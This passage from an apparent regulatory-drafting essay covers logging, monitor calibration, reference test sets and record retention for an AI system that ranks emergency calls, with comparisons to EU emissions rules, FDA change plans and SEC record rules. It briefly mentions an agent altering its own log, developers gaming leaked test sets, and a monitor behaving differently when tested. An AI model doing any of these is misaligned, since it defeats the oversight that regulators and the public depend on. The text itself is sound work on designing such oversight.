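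Much of that list suits software that breaks down visibly. A call ranked too low produces no error code, and nobody knows at the time that the ranking is wrong. The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, which includes a wrong ranking, but a discrepancy can't trigger logging before anyone has found it. A provider could log every fault on the list and the outsider still couldn't calculate a miss rate.

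The draft doesn't impose a schema, meaning a fixed layout of named fields. An entry can include a time, a source, an event code, the recorded content and a severity level, and an annex offers an example data model that providers can adapt. Where applicable, the provider must justify its criteria for choosing events and specify its data structures. An outsider should therefore at least be able to find out what each field means.

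Both texts were still unfinished in July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, listed them as under development. They had reached different stages:

| | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest stage | Enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, from 28 May 2026 | Final draft, by June 2026 |
| Planned European publication | 30 May 2027 | 14 June 2027 |

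*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Serbia's standards institute ISS, gives 27 July as the closing date for the enquiry. The German project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in its title, which suggests that the international edition is out or close to it, but it still labels the European version a final draft. If CEN keeps to its timetable, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months with the finished standards before their logging duties begin. Until the standards are finished, a rule should not rely on the clause numbers or exact wording of either draft.

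### Logging every case or only a sample

The ambulance service needs little storage to keep everything. If the average call lasts five minutes and is recorded at 64 kilobits a second, a month's 20,000 recordings take up about 48 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The other fields add very little.

Logging is harder for systems that analyse continuous video or check a billion posts a day. ISO/IEC warn that it adds costs and can slow the system down, and in their draft they ask only for a logging frequency that is technically feasible and lets the firm manage the risk. Many firms will reasonably want to keep only a sample.

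If the ambulance service logged a random 10% of its calls, it could still estimate the error rate without bias, but it would have no record of nine in ten disputed calls. It could also miss a rare fault. If a software bug misranked ten calls in a month, there would be a 35% chance that the log contained none of them, and only a 26% chance that it contained at least two, the minimum needed to notice a pattern.

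The log would also be too small for the earlier trigger, because a monthly audit of 2,000 calls would use all of it. If the reviewers found 30 to 39 errors, the service would have no calls left for the compulsory second sample.

A compromise for very busy systems is to keep a short entry for every case, with the time, versions, output, score and threshold, and the full input only for a random sample. An outsider could count all the cases and alerts and estimate the errors, but could reconstruct only the sampled cases. The drafter should decide openly whether people affected by the other cases can do without a full record.

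Keeping full records only when the monitor raises an alert saves space but leaves out the errors the monitor misses. An outsider reading the log would find only the 120 caught errors, so the miss rate would appear to be 0% instead of 40%, and the error rate 0.6% instead of 1%. If the monitor broke down and flagged nothing, the log would be empty and the month would appear to have had no errors.

Setting the logging threshold below the alert threshold reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. In the earlier example, the most suspicious fifth of the unflagged calls contained 60 of the 80 missed errors. A log of those calls and the flagged ones would give a miss rate of 60 ÷ 180, or 33%, and reviewers couldn't find the other 20 errors because the log wouldn't include them.

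The international draft permits logging that starts only when a measurement crosses a threshold, and gives the example of logging more often during a cyberattack. This is sensible for investigating attacks, but the operator also needs a random sample that covers the cases no detector flagged. The operator may sample suspicious cases more heavily, as long as the log records each case's chance of selection.

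### Missing and altered records

A log may look complete but have gaps. Suppose the telephone exchange connected 20,000 emergency calls in a month, but the log has only 19,800 entries, and 1% of those are errors. If the system had ranked all 200 missing calls too low, the true error rate would be about 2%. That is unlikely, but the missing calls may not be a random sample either, since the fault that stopped the logging could also have disturbed the rankings.

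The service can't find such gaps from the log alone. Numbering the entries helps only if the system assigns a number before anything fails. A count from a separate source, such as the exchange, is better. The rule can require the operator to compare that count with the log every month. ISO/IEC would have providers document how the system reacts when the log runs out of memory. For an emergency service, the system should presumably keep ranking calls and record the gap afterwards.

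An operator can also alter its logs later, and one facing a fine has a reason to do so. The international draft requires organisations to identify what they need in order to protect the integrity of their logs, and it describes checks for tampering with the data, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

One common way to detect changes to a log is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An operator that controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so it also has to deposit the latest one with an outsider, perhaps once a day. If the operator then changes an entry made before the deposit, the recalculated fingerprint will not match the deposited one.

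Copying the log to an independent archive would work too, so the rule only needs to require that an outsider can detect changes. None of these methods prevents someone from writing a false entry. The monthly comparison with the exchange and the second clinician's review are better protection against that. Operators have honest reasons to correct entries, such as when a hospital revises a diagnosis, and they should add the correction as a new entry without erasing the old one.

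### Callers' privacy

An emergency call can contain a name, an address and details of an illness or an assault. For the recomputation test, the statistician needs only the numerical fields and the clinicians' verdicts, so the recordings can stay in a separate store for the few people who judge individual calls. The international draft similarly tells organisations to take account of the different purposes for which people use logs.

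Both drafts define de-identification as removing the association between a person and the details that identify them. If the service did this immediately after a call, it could never match the ranking with what the crew found. It can instead replace the caller's name with a code and keep the key elsewhere until the reviewers have closed the case.

Fingerprints make deletion easier because the service can erase a recording and keep its fingerprint without breaking the chain. But the service should not fingerprint a phone number by itself, because someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and find the match.

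### Agents that take many steps

The table of fields is designed for one input and one output per call. An AI agent works through a task in several steps, many of which are tool calls, meaning requests to other software for information or action. If a later version of the ranking system made 50 tool calls per emergency call, to look up medical records, read ambulance positions and so on, the log would record a million tool calls a month.

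Each tool call needs its own entry with the request, the response, its place in the sequence and the identifier of the emergency call. The log often has to hold a copy of the response rather than a reference to it. For example, the map of ambulance positions that the agent saw at 21:07 no longer exists at 21:10.

Sampling individual tool calls would rarely capture related steps together. For example, the agent might open the wrong patient's file and then lower the caller's urgency because of what it read there. An independent 10% sample of tool calls would include both steps only 1% of the time, while a 10% sample of whole tasks would include both, and everything in between, 10% of the time.

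The two drafts allow this. CEN notes that events can form a sequence or a causal chain, and the international draft requires logs to connect related events where this is relevant, technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. A rule for agents should probably require the shared identifier without those conditions, because it adds almost no burden and timestamps alone may not show the order of steps that run at the same time on different machines.

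An agent that can edit files might change or delete its own log, even by accident. The international draft allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system. For agents, the rule should require that the log be protected from changes by the agent, and let the engineers decide how.

### Whether open duties produce incomparable logs

The main objection to an open logging duty is that every firm will log differently. One ambulance service might record urgency in five categories and another on a scale from 0 to 100. One might log an "override" whenever a dispatcher opens a call, and the other only when the dispatcher changes the ranking. To compare them, a regulator would first have to translate each log into common terms, and small regulators may not have anyone who can.

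BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for the European standard based on a November 2022 draft of the Act, called for machine-readable schemas and common definitions to address this problem. AI auditors had told its author that they struggled with how firms defined metrics and passed on technical data. The proposal also argued that a ready-made schema, supported by free software, could cut costs for small firms.

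But a complete schema can also become outdated. One designed for systems with a single output would have had no obvious place for an agent's 50 tool calls. A better rule would require a minimum set of common fields, define each one, and let firms store and format their logs as they like. When the regulator asks, the operator exports the common fields as a table. A sector regulator could go further and publish a template for emergency calls, which small services could adopt unchanged.

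Even with common fields, a suspicion score of 0.31 from one monitor has no fixed relation to 0.31 from another, so a regulator should compare services on errors and missed errors and use the scores only within one service. The human action field needs an especially careful definition because "override" can easily mean two things.

For the ambulance service, the duty might read as follows, alongside the recomputation test and an annex that defines the fields:

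> The operator shall keep an entry for every emergency call, with at least the fields in the annex, and shall add the later outcome for every call it reviews. It may choose how to store and format its logs, but shall supply these fields as a table on request. Each month it shall compare the number of entries with the telephone exchange's count and report any difference. It shall correct entries by adding new ones. An outsider shall be able to detect any change or deletion made more than one day after the original entry. The operator shall reassess the fields after every update and every serious incident, and may add fields but not remove those in the annex.

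## Writing the calibration duty

The log entry for call 48213 has a monitor score of 0.31 and an alert threshold of 0.60. An outsider can use the entry to confirm that the monitor followed its settings, but not whether 0.60 was a sensible threshold or whether 0.31 means a 31% chance of error. Engineers use "calibration" to mean both choosing the threshold and making scores match actual error rates, so a firm could meet a rule that requires only "regular calibration" by doing whichever is easier.

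Probability calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a monitor gives many calls a 10% chance of error, about 10% of them should be wrong. Monitor calibration means testing and adjusting the monitor against reference cases whose correct answers are known.

A monitor can score errors higher than correct rankings and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Every call that the emergency monitor flags scores at least 0.60, yet only 120 of the 1,000 flagged calls (12%) contain errors, so its scores can't be accurate probabilities of error. This does no harm if the service uses the scores only to decide which calls to flag, because errors then only need to score higher than correct rankings. It matters if a dispatcher sees "31%" on a screen and acts on it, or if the firm uses the scores to estimate its error rate without human review. A rule should probably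 require probability calibration only in cases like these.

### Checking stated probabilities

The simplest check is to count the errors in a group of calls with the same stated probability. Among 1,000 calls that each have a 10% chance of error, the expected number is 100. The typical chance variation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, and 1.96 times that is about 19. So 81 to 119 errors is within ordinary chance, and 130 would be strong evidence that the monitor understates the risk.

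A firm can pass this check even when its probabilities are wrong. If the true rate were 12%, the count would still fall between 81 and 119 nearly half the time. A firm that checked ten such groups would also see at least one failure about a third of the time, even if its probabilities were perfect.

Firms often prefer one figure for all the probabilities together. The usual choice is the expected calibration error (ECE). The firm sorts its cases into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculates

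ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |f_b − p_b|

where N is the number of cases, n_b the number in bin b, f_b the share of them that were errors, and p_b their average stated probability. A perfect score is zero.

The bins distort this figure in two opposite ways. First, they can hide mistakes that cancel out. Suppose one bin holds 1,000 calls. 500 have a stated 5% chance of error, but 15% of them are errors. The other 500 have a stated 15% chance, but 5% of them are errors. The average stated probability and the observed error rate are both 10%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though every stated probability in it is off by ten points. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) therefore treats binned calibration as weaker than true calibration.

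Chance, by contrast, pushes the figure upward. The observed rate in a bin almost never equals the stated probability exactly, and the formula counts every difference as error. As *V-ECE* (2026) points out, the usual estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If each of the 1,000 calls above has a true 10% chance of error and all go into one bin, the ECE averages 0.8 percentage points. If the firm splits the same calls into ten bins of 100, it averages 2.4 points.

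The size of this bias can also differ between models, according to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), so a firm that compares two monitors by ECE might buy the worse one. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the bias and found the number of bins that minimises it. Newer estimators can err in the firm's favour. For example, *V-ECE* first fits a correction to the model's probabilities and then measures on fresh data how much the correction helps, so a poor correction makes the model look better calibrated than it is. A limit such as "ECE below 2 points" means little unless the rule also requires the firm to declare its estimator, bins and sample size in advance.

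That limit works even less well when errors are rare. If 1% of calls contain errors, a monitor that gave every call a zero chance of error would have an ECE of 1 percentage point and would pass. One that gave every call a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated. Neither would help a dispatcher choose which calls to check. For the ambulance service, it seems better to check calibration separately in each band of predicted probability, especially the high bands that staff act on.

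The rule should also apply its tolerance to the upper end of a confidence interval for the calibration error, so that a small sample doesn't make passing easier. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows how to calculate this interval for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps.

### Calibrating the monitor

For most monitors the second kind of calibration matters more, and a rule can specify its steps without naming a method (the figures are again placeholders):

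> Before using a monitor, the operator shall test it on a reference set of calls with established correct rankings, including at least 400 that the system ranked too low. The operator shall record the alert threshold, the miss rate and the false alarm rate. It shall repeat the test every six months, before using any new version of the ranking system, the monitor or the monitor's prompt, and after any lasting change in the population of callers. The 95% interval for the increase in the miss rate since the first test shall stay below 5 percentage points, and the false alarm rate shall stay below the limit in the operator's plan. The operator shall not use a new version that fails these limits.

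A small edit to an AI monitor's prompt, the written instructions it receives, can change which calls the monitor flags. The model behind the monitor can also change without the operator knowing, as in Li's experiments with replaced scoring models. That possibility is one reason to repeat the test at fixed intervals.

The audit sample isn't enough on its own, because a month's audit of 1,900 unflagged calls finds about eight missed errors, and only after those callers have waited. A reference set with 400 errors gives the miss rate to within about 5 percentage points, and the service can use it before a new version handles any real calls. But a reference set contains old calls, so it can't reveal new kinds of error. The two are most useful together. If the audit finds more missed errors while the monitor's results on the reference set stay the same, either the calls or the ranking system has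 probably changed.

The clause should state whether the tolerance applies to the estimated increase in missed errors or to its whole confidence interval. Suppose the current monitor misses 160 of the 400 errors (40%) and a new version misses 172 (43%). Both process the same calls, so the service can compare them case by case. If the new version misses 30 errors that the old one caught and catches 18 that the old one missed, the increase is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 6.4. The new version passes if the 5-point tolerance applies to the estimate and fails if it applies to the whole interval. The clause above uses the whole interval because the service can keep the old version while it collects more cases.

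### How the EU calibrates smokestack monitors

EU law has long imposed a duty like this on power stations and waste incinerators. *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) generally requires combustion plants with a capacity of 100 megawatts or more to measure sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust continuously, and it caps the uncertainty of those measurements. At the emission limit, the 95% confidence interval of a single result may not exceed 10% of the limit for carbon monoxide, 20% for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and 30% for dust. Waste incinerators have the same four caps, plus 30% for total organic carbon and 40% for hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride.

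The authorities subtract the interval before they judge compliance. Some coal plants have a sulphur dioxide limit of 200 milligrams per cubic metre, so the deduction is 40, and a measured hourly average of 230 counts as 190. As the directive is worded, the deduction is the full permitted interval however good the instrument is, so a plant with a perfect instrument and steady emissions of 230 would comply. A drafter who copies the deduction should allow for this when setting the limit. The cap on the interval is the better part to copy, because it stops a firm from gaining a larger allowance by measuring badly. The minimum power requirement in the trigger clause for emergency calls serves the same purpose.

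The directive also limits missing data. A day is invalid if more than three of its hourly averages are invalid because of a fault or maintenance. If a plant loses more than ten days a year this way, the authority must require the plant to make its measuring system more reliable.

All this looks like a performance-based rule, but the directive fixes much of the technique as well. Sampling, analysis and calibration must follow CEN standards where they exist, and the plant must compare its instruments with a reference method at least once a year. The main standard is EN 14181, and CEN's *Stationary source emissions* sets out its procedures. The last column of the table adds a rough counterpart for the emergency calls:

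| Step in EN 14181 | Who does it | What happens | Emergency-call counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability (QAL1) | Operator, usually by buying a certified instrument | Evidence that the instrument suits the plant | Test before purchase |
| Calibration (QAL2) | Accredited laboratory | Parallel measurements with a reference method, every five years or after a significant change | Full test on the reference set |
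| Ongoing checks (QAL3) | Operator | Readings at zero and at a known higher level, plotted on control charts with warning and action limits | Weekly rerun of a few fixed calls |
| Annual test | Accredited laboratory | A smaller set of parallel measurements | Outside clinicians review a fresh sample |

Pollution Solutions' *Revision to the Quality Assurance Standard of Automated Measuring Systems EN14181* describes how an operator can choose its instrument but has little freedom in how to calibrate it. An earlier edition of the standard, CEN's *Stationary source emissions* (2004), even had a binding annex on one type of control chart, CUSUM, which adds up successive deviations to reveal small but persistent drift.

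Fixed procedures can be expensive. The calibration was valid only up to 10% above the highest concentration the laboratory measured during its three-day campaign. According to an article in Envirotech Online, written before the standard's 2014 revision, emissions from many power stations vary far more than that over a year. Strictly, each breach required another costly campaign, which often improved the calibration only slightly. The clause for the ambulance service could cause the same problem if every cold week counted as a change of population, so it refers to a "lasting" change.

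A laboratory can buy gas of a known concentration for checking smokestack monitors, but the correct urgency of a call depends on the judgement of clinicians, who sometimes disagree. An AI rule therefore has to regulate how people establish the reference answers, while emissions rules can rely largely on chemistry.

### Conformal prediction

A firm could meet the calibration duty with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past cases to set a limit with a known error rate. In the most common version, the system gives a set of possible answers, such as "category 2 or 3", and the method makes the set just large enough to include the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. A firm can set an alert threshold in the same way.

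Suppose the ambulance service wants to miss at most 20% of errors and has 400 past errors that nobody used to build the monitor. The service ranks these errors by suspicion score, from lowest to highest. It multiplies 400 + 1 by 20%, rounds down to 80, and uses the 80th lowest score as the threshold. The monitor then flags every call that scores at or above the threshold.

This works because a new error is equally likely to fall anywhere among the old errors when they are ordered by score. With 400 old errors there are 401 possible places, and the new error goes unflagged only if it lands in one of the lowest 80, which has a probability of 80/401, or just under 20%. The argument doesn't depend on what kind of model produces the scores or on whether the scores are accurate probabilities. The same guarantee would hold for a bad monitor, but its threshold would be so low that it flagged a huge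 number of correct rankings.

The guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets the service might have drawn. The true miss rate for any one set will typically be between 16% and 24%, and will be above 20% for nearly half of the sets. If the rule requires 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 20%, the service should use about the 67th lowest score instead. A drafter who accepts "a conformal guarantee" without asking which kind may get much weaker protection than expected.

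Both versions assume that old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Drift breaks this assumption. If half of next year's errors were of a new type, and the monitor missed 60% of those and still missed 20% of the rest, the overall miss rate would rise from 20% to 40% with the threshold unchanged.

Ordinary drift detectors may be a poor guide to how much coverage conformal prediction loses when the data change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested standard detectors on eight supply-chain tasks. They signalled a change in all eight, but the strength of the signal had almost no relation to the loss of coverage (the correlation was at most 0.19). The model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks. That is promising,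 but 16 tasks are few, and the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.96.

Researchers have also tried to correct for drift, and *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) summarises two approaches. The first gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If winter brings more calls about breathing problems, the service would give past calls about them more weight when it sets the threshold. This approach requires accurate weights and fails if the link between the calls and the correct answers has changed too. The second gives more weight to recent cases, which helps when the change is gradual, but the service needs a steady supply of newly reviewed calls.

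*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tests methods for changes that nobody has identified beforehand. In one comparison, the standard method's sets included the right answer 77% of the time, while the sets from three audited versions included it 87% to 93% of the time. The higher rates required larger sets, which averaged eight or nine possible answers instead of about seven.

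The rule doesn't need to mention any of these methods. An operator that uses one still has to retest its monitor and audit current calls, and would find out from those results whether the correction worked.

### Approving later changes in advance

The clause requires a test before every new version, but it doesn't settle whether the regulator must approve each one. For AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid repeated approvals by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

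A plan has three parts, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling an illegal device.

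The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance includes a hypothetical example similar to the emergency monitor. A hospital alarm detects when a patient is becoming unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms and requires the share of real emergencies detected to stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained alarm passes, the maker can release it. If the maker finds that the alarm can also predict instability and wants to advertise that, it must submit a new application, because the plan didn't cover that claim.

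If a change fails its test, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software retrained its model as planned but had to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in its protocol, so it also needed a new application. An ambulance service that replaced its two clinicians with an AI reviewer should have to go back to the regulator for the same reason.

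The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. This is well worth copying. If each version were compared only with the previous one and allowed a miss rate 2 points higher, five updates could raise the emergency monitor's miss rate from 40% to 50% without failing a test.

The idea is spreading, at least in published documents. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, under which the criteria for accepting a change should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The document leaves the figures to the manufacturer and the authority that reviews the plan.

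Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised in the US from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4%). The study could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One plausible reason is that a firm must be able to describe its future changes in advance, which is easier for an alarm than for a general-purpose model. An AI rule should therefore make advance approval optional and keep an ordinary route for unforeseen changes.

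### Who supplies the reference set

All these tests depend on the reference set, so whoever chooses its cases has a lot of influence over the result. The developer has the technical skill and perhaps data from many customers, but it benefits from choosing cases that its system handles well. The ambulance service knows its own callers but has few errors to draw on. At an error rate of 1%, clinicians would have to review about 40,000 random calls to find 400 errors.

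The service could save money by reusing errors it has already found, as long as it counts each error that the monitor missed and a one-in-ten audit found as ten errors. Otherwise, verification bias would make the monitor look far better than it is. The service could also create errors by lowering the urgency of correctly ranked calls, but these may be easier to catch than real mistakes.

It would probably be best for an independent body to hold one shared set of cases for many ambulance services, with local cases added for accents or conditions that the set lacks. This would spread the cost of clinical review. The emissions rules are a precedent, since they use accredited laboratories.

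The body also has to prevent the developer from accessing the set. If the developer trains the monitor on the reference calls, it can pass because it has learned the answers. The FDA addresses this problem through "sequestration", which means that the manufacturer has no access to the test data for development. In its 2024 text, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will shield the data from the start of collection, how they will keep them separate during retraining, and what they will do if they use the same test data more than once.

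Whoever divides emergency call data should do so by incident rather than by call, because ten people may phone about the same crash. Testing can also leak the reference calls, because if the monitor runs on the developer's servers, the service hands over the calls with every test. The service should run the test on machines that the developer can't read, or at least have a contract that forbids the developer to keep the calls.

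Repeated testing leaks information about the test set even if the developer never sees a call. Suppose the developer submits 20 versions that each truly miss 40% of errors, though not the same ones. On a test set of 400 errors, the best version will appear to miss only about 35%. The independent body should limit the number of attempts, record all of them, and tell the developer only whether each version passed. The developer should choose its alert threshold using cases outside the test set, and the body should replace part of the set every year.

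Some leaks will happen anyway, but the regulator can check for them using calls that arrived after the developer finished training the monitor, since the monitor can't have learned those. If the monitor misses 20% of the errors in the reference set but 40% of similar errors in recent calls, the set may have leaked or become outdated, or the monitor may behave differently when tested. In the first two cases the independent body needs new reference calls, and in all three the service should stop relying on the 20% figure.

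## Deciding how long records are kept and who may inspect them

The rule needs a retention period and a right of access, because otherwise the ambulance service could delete its records or refuse to show them. A regulator who suspects that a reference set has leaked needs the monitor's results on recent calls, while a family that suspects a fatal delay needs the records of one call, perhaps from years ago.

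### The periods in the AI Act

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, and each party has to keep only the logs under its control. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system is placed on the market or put into service.

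Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep their logs and technical documentation as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

The July 2026 amendments left these provisions unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Only their starting dates moved, as did those of most other high-risk rules.

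Technical documentation must be kept for ten years but logs for as little as six months, so an inspector in the third year could read the declared error rate of 1% but might find only six months of logs to compare it with. The ten years start at the system's release, so if a design stayed in service for 12 years, its developer could discard the documentation while dispatchers still relied on the system. The six-month minimum covers only automatic logs, not the clinicians' verdicts needed to calculate a miss rate.

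### Deriving a period from its purposes

"Appropriate to the intended purpose" doesn't tell a firm how to arrive at a number. A drafter can get one by asking when somebody might need a record for the last time. That could be someone investigating a single harm or someone recomputing a reported figure, so the retention period should be the longer of

- the delay before harm shows + the time to report it or claim compensation
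- the time to gather enough cases + the time to review and inspect them

For the ambulance service, most harm shows within days, but a hospital may need longer to establish that a late ambulance caused a lasting disability. If three months covers nearly all cases and national law gives patients three years to sue, the first sum is 39 months. The delay can be much longer for other systems. If hiring software rejects women unfairly, the pattern may emerge only when someone compares thousands of applications.

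The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can generally impose fines for up to five years after an infringement ends. By then, an operator that deleted its logs after six months would have little evidence left for the Office or for its own defence.

The second sum depends on the smallest group that the rule is meant to protect. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 monthly calls come from one rural district, the system ranks 1% of them too low, and clinicians review them all. The table shows how well the service could detect a doubling of that rate, with each trigger set to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%:

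| Months of calls | Expected errors at 1% | At 2% | Trigger | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 65% |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 19 | 87% |
| 12 | 24 | 48 | 33 | 99% |

Six months of calls is usually enough to detect a doubling, but one month isn't enough to do so reliably. The service has to keep records for longer than the six months of collection, because otherwise it would start deleting the oldest entries before the clinicians had judged the newest. Adding one month for review and six for a regulator to request a recomputation brings the total to 13 months.

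Errors that the monitor misses are rarer still. At a miss rate of 40%, the district would have 0.8 of them a month, so the service would need 15 months to expect 12. Adding the same seven months for review and inspection gives 22 months. The first sum gave 39 months, which is longer, so 39 months is the outer limit on how long this service keeps records, although the service need not keep every kind of record that long.

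### Irreversible harm in the draft European standard

CEN's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, also ties retention to harm. According to a table in the draft, if the harm from any hazardous situation the provider has identified is irreversible, the logs must cover the period "until the harm can be identified and attributed". A death after a late ambulance is irreversible, so the emergency-call system would fall under this requirement.

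This is a better starting point than a flat six months because the period grows with the delay. But it corresponds only to the first term of the first sum, so a drafter still has to add time for a claim. The requirement also depends on which hazards the provider has identified, so a provider that overlooks a hazard could have a shorter period.

The phrase "can be identified" doesn't set a date either. CEN's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights even when the people affected don't know about it, and some of them may never find out. One workable reading is the time by which, say, 95% of harms of that kind normally come to light.

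A firm should estimate how long harms take to appear from hospital records or compensation claims rather than from its own logs, which are kept for less time. If it deletes its logs after six months, it will never trace a harm that takes a year to appear back to its AI system, and its data will seem to show that six months is enough.

### Reconciling retention with data protection law

Under the storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and Articles 19 and 26(6) allow other laws, "in particular" data protection law, to override the six-month minimum. These articles don't specify whether the GDPR's general principle is enough to shorten that period or whether a more specific provision is needed.

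An AI authority might therefore consider an operator's choice of 12 months too short, while a data protection authority considers it too long. A rule that sets the period and states its purposes would remove much of this risk for operators, because they could point to a legal obligation. The two sums above would also help justify the length.

Different records can also have different periods. For the ambulance service, a schedule might look like this:

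| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings and crew reports | 22 months | Reviewers and inspectors need them to judge calls |
| Log entries and clinicians' verdicts, with names replaced by codes | 39 months | They show how the system and staff handled a call |
| A random 5% of recordings, stored under codes | 39 months | Clinicians can compare several winters by the same standard |
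| Records under legal hold | Until the dispute or investigation ends | Someone may need them as evidence |
| Monthly counts | Ten years after the system's last use | They show long-term trends |

A legal hold suspends deletion for particular records. A complaint, a serious incident or an order from the regulator should trigger one. A death recorded by the crew should too, since a grieving family may not complain within 22 months. Even with these holds, someone who first complained about a non-fatal delay in month 30 would usually find the log entry but not the recording.

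Recordings under legal hold are unsuitable for calculating error rates, because deaths and complaints are far more common among them than among ordinary calls. The random 5% sample avoids this problem, but it is still personal data, because the service may be able to link a code to a caller and a voice alone can identify someone. It therefore needs a time limit too.

Counts are the least intrusive records, but they can't be used to answer new questions. If a regulator later decided that only calls ranked two levels too low should count as errors, a monthly total of 200 errors wouldn't show how many still qualified. The service can reduce this problem by counting the calls for each combination of system ranking and correct ranking, which takes a table of 25 cells if there are five urgency categories. In a district with two errors a month, however, neighbours might identify a caller even from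 a count, so the service should not publish figures for such small groups.

Comparing groups can require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended to deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. The ambulance service could rely on this for an audit sample, but probably not for recording every caller's ethnicity for 39 months.

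The retention clause might read:

> The operator shall keep each type of record for the period in the annex and then delete it, unless a legal hold applies. A complaint, a serious incident, a death or an order from the regulator starts a legal hold on the records concerned. The operator shall not shorten the period for existing records without the regulator's consent.

### How the SEC replaced a named storage technique

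Keeping records for a long time is of little use if the operator can secretly rewrite them. American securities regulators have prescribed a specific technique for preventing this. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. In 1997 the SEC allowed them to keep electronic records, but only in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM).

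According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the agency meant the rule to be neutral about technology but had optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind. Firms that wanted to use anything else had to give 90 days' notice. The SEC later interpreted the rule more broadly. In 2003 it accepted combinations of hardware and software that prevented overwriting, and in 2019 software alone.

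These interpretations did not solve the main problem. A firm's working systems change with every trade, so many firms copied their records into a separate WORM archive solely for compliance. The SEC's staff rarely asked for the archived copies, and did so only when they suspected tampering. Firms usually produced records from their working systems, where they were easier to retrieve.

In 2017, trade associations petitioned the SEC to replace its write-once, read-many (WORM) storage requirement with a principle. The wording under discussion would have required "appropriate systems and controls" to ensure that records were authentic and reliable. The SEC rejected that wording because it lacked a "specific and testable outcome" and might add nothing to the existing duty to preserve records.

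In October 2022, the SEC kept write-once, read-many (WORM) storage as an option and added an alternative: a system that can recreate the original of any modified or deleted record. The system must also keep an audit trail. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) lists for small firms what the trail must include: every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action, the person responsible where there is one, and anything else needed to authenticate the record and recreate the original.

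An examiner could test this in an afternoon by having the firm alter one dummy record, delete another and then produce both originals. The Financial Services Institute, a trade association, objected that the audit trail was a technology requirement. This is partly true because the SEC prescribes what the trail must contain, but firms can choose how to produce it and use their ordinary business systems. The SEC also removed some wording that might have become outdated. It dropped the word "computer" from its definition of a recordkeeping system and allowed other forms of redundancy in place of a second backup system.

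In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the agency's chair noted that it had last updated these rules 25 years earlier. The amendments came five years after the industry petitioned for them.

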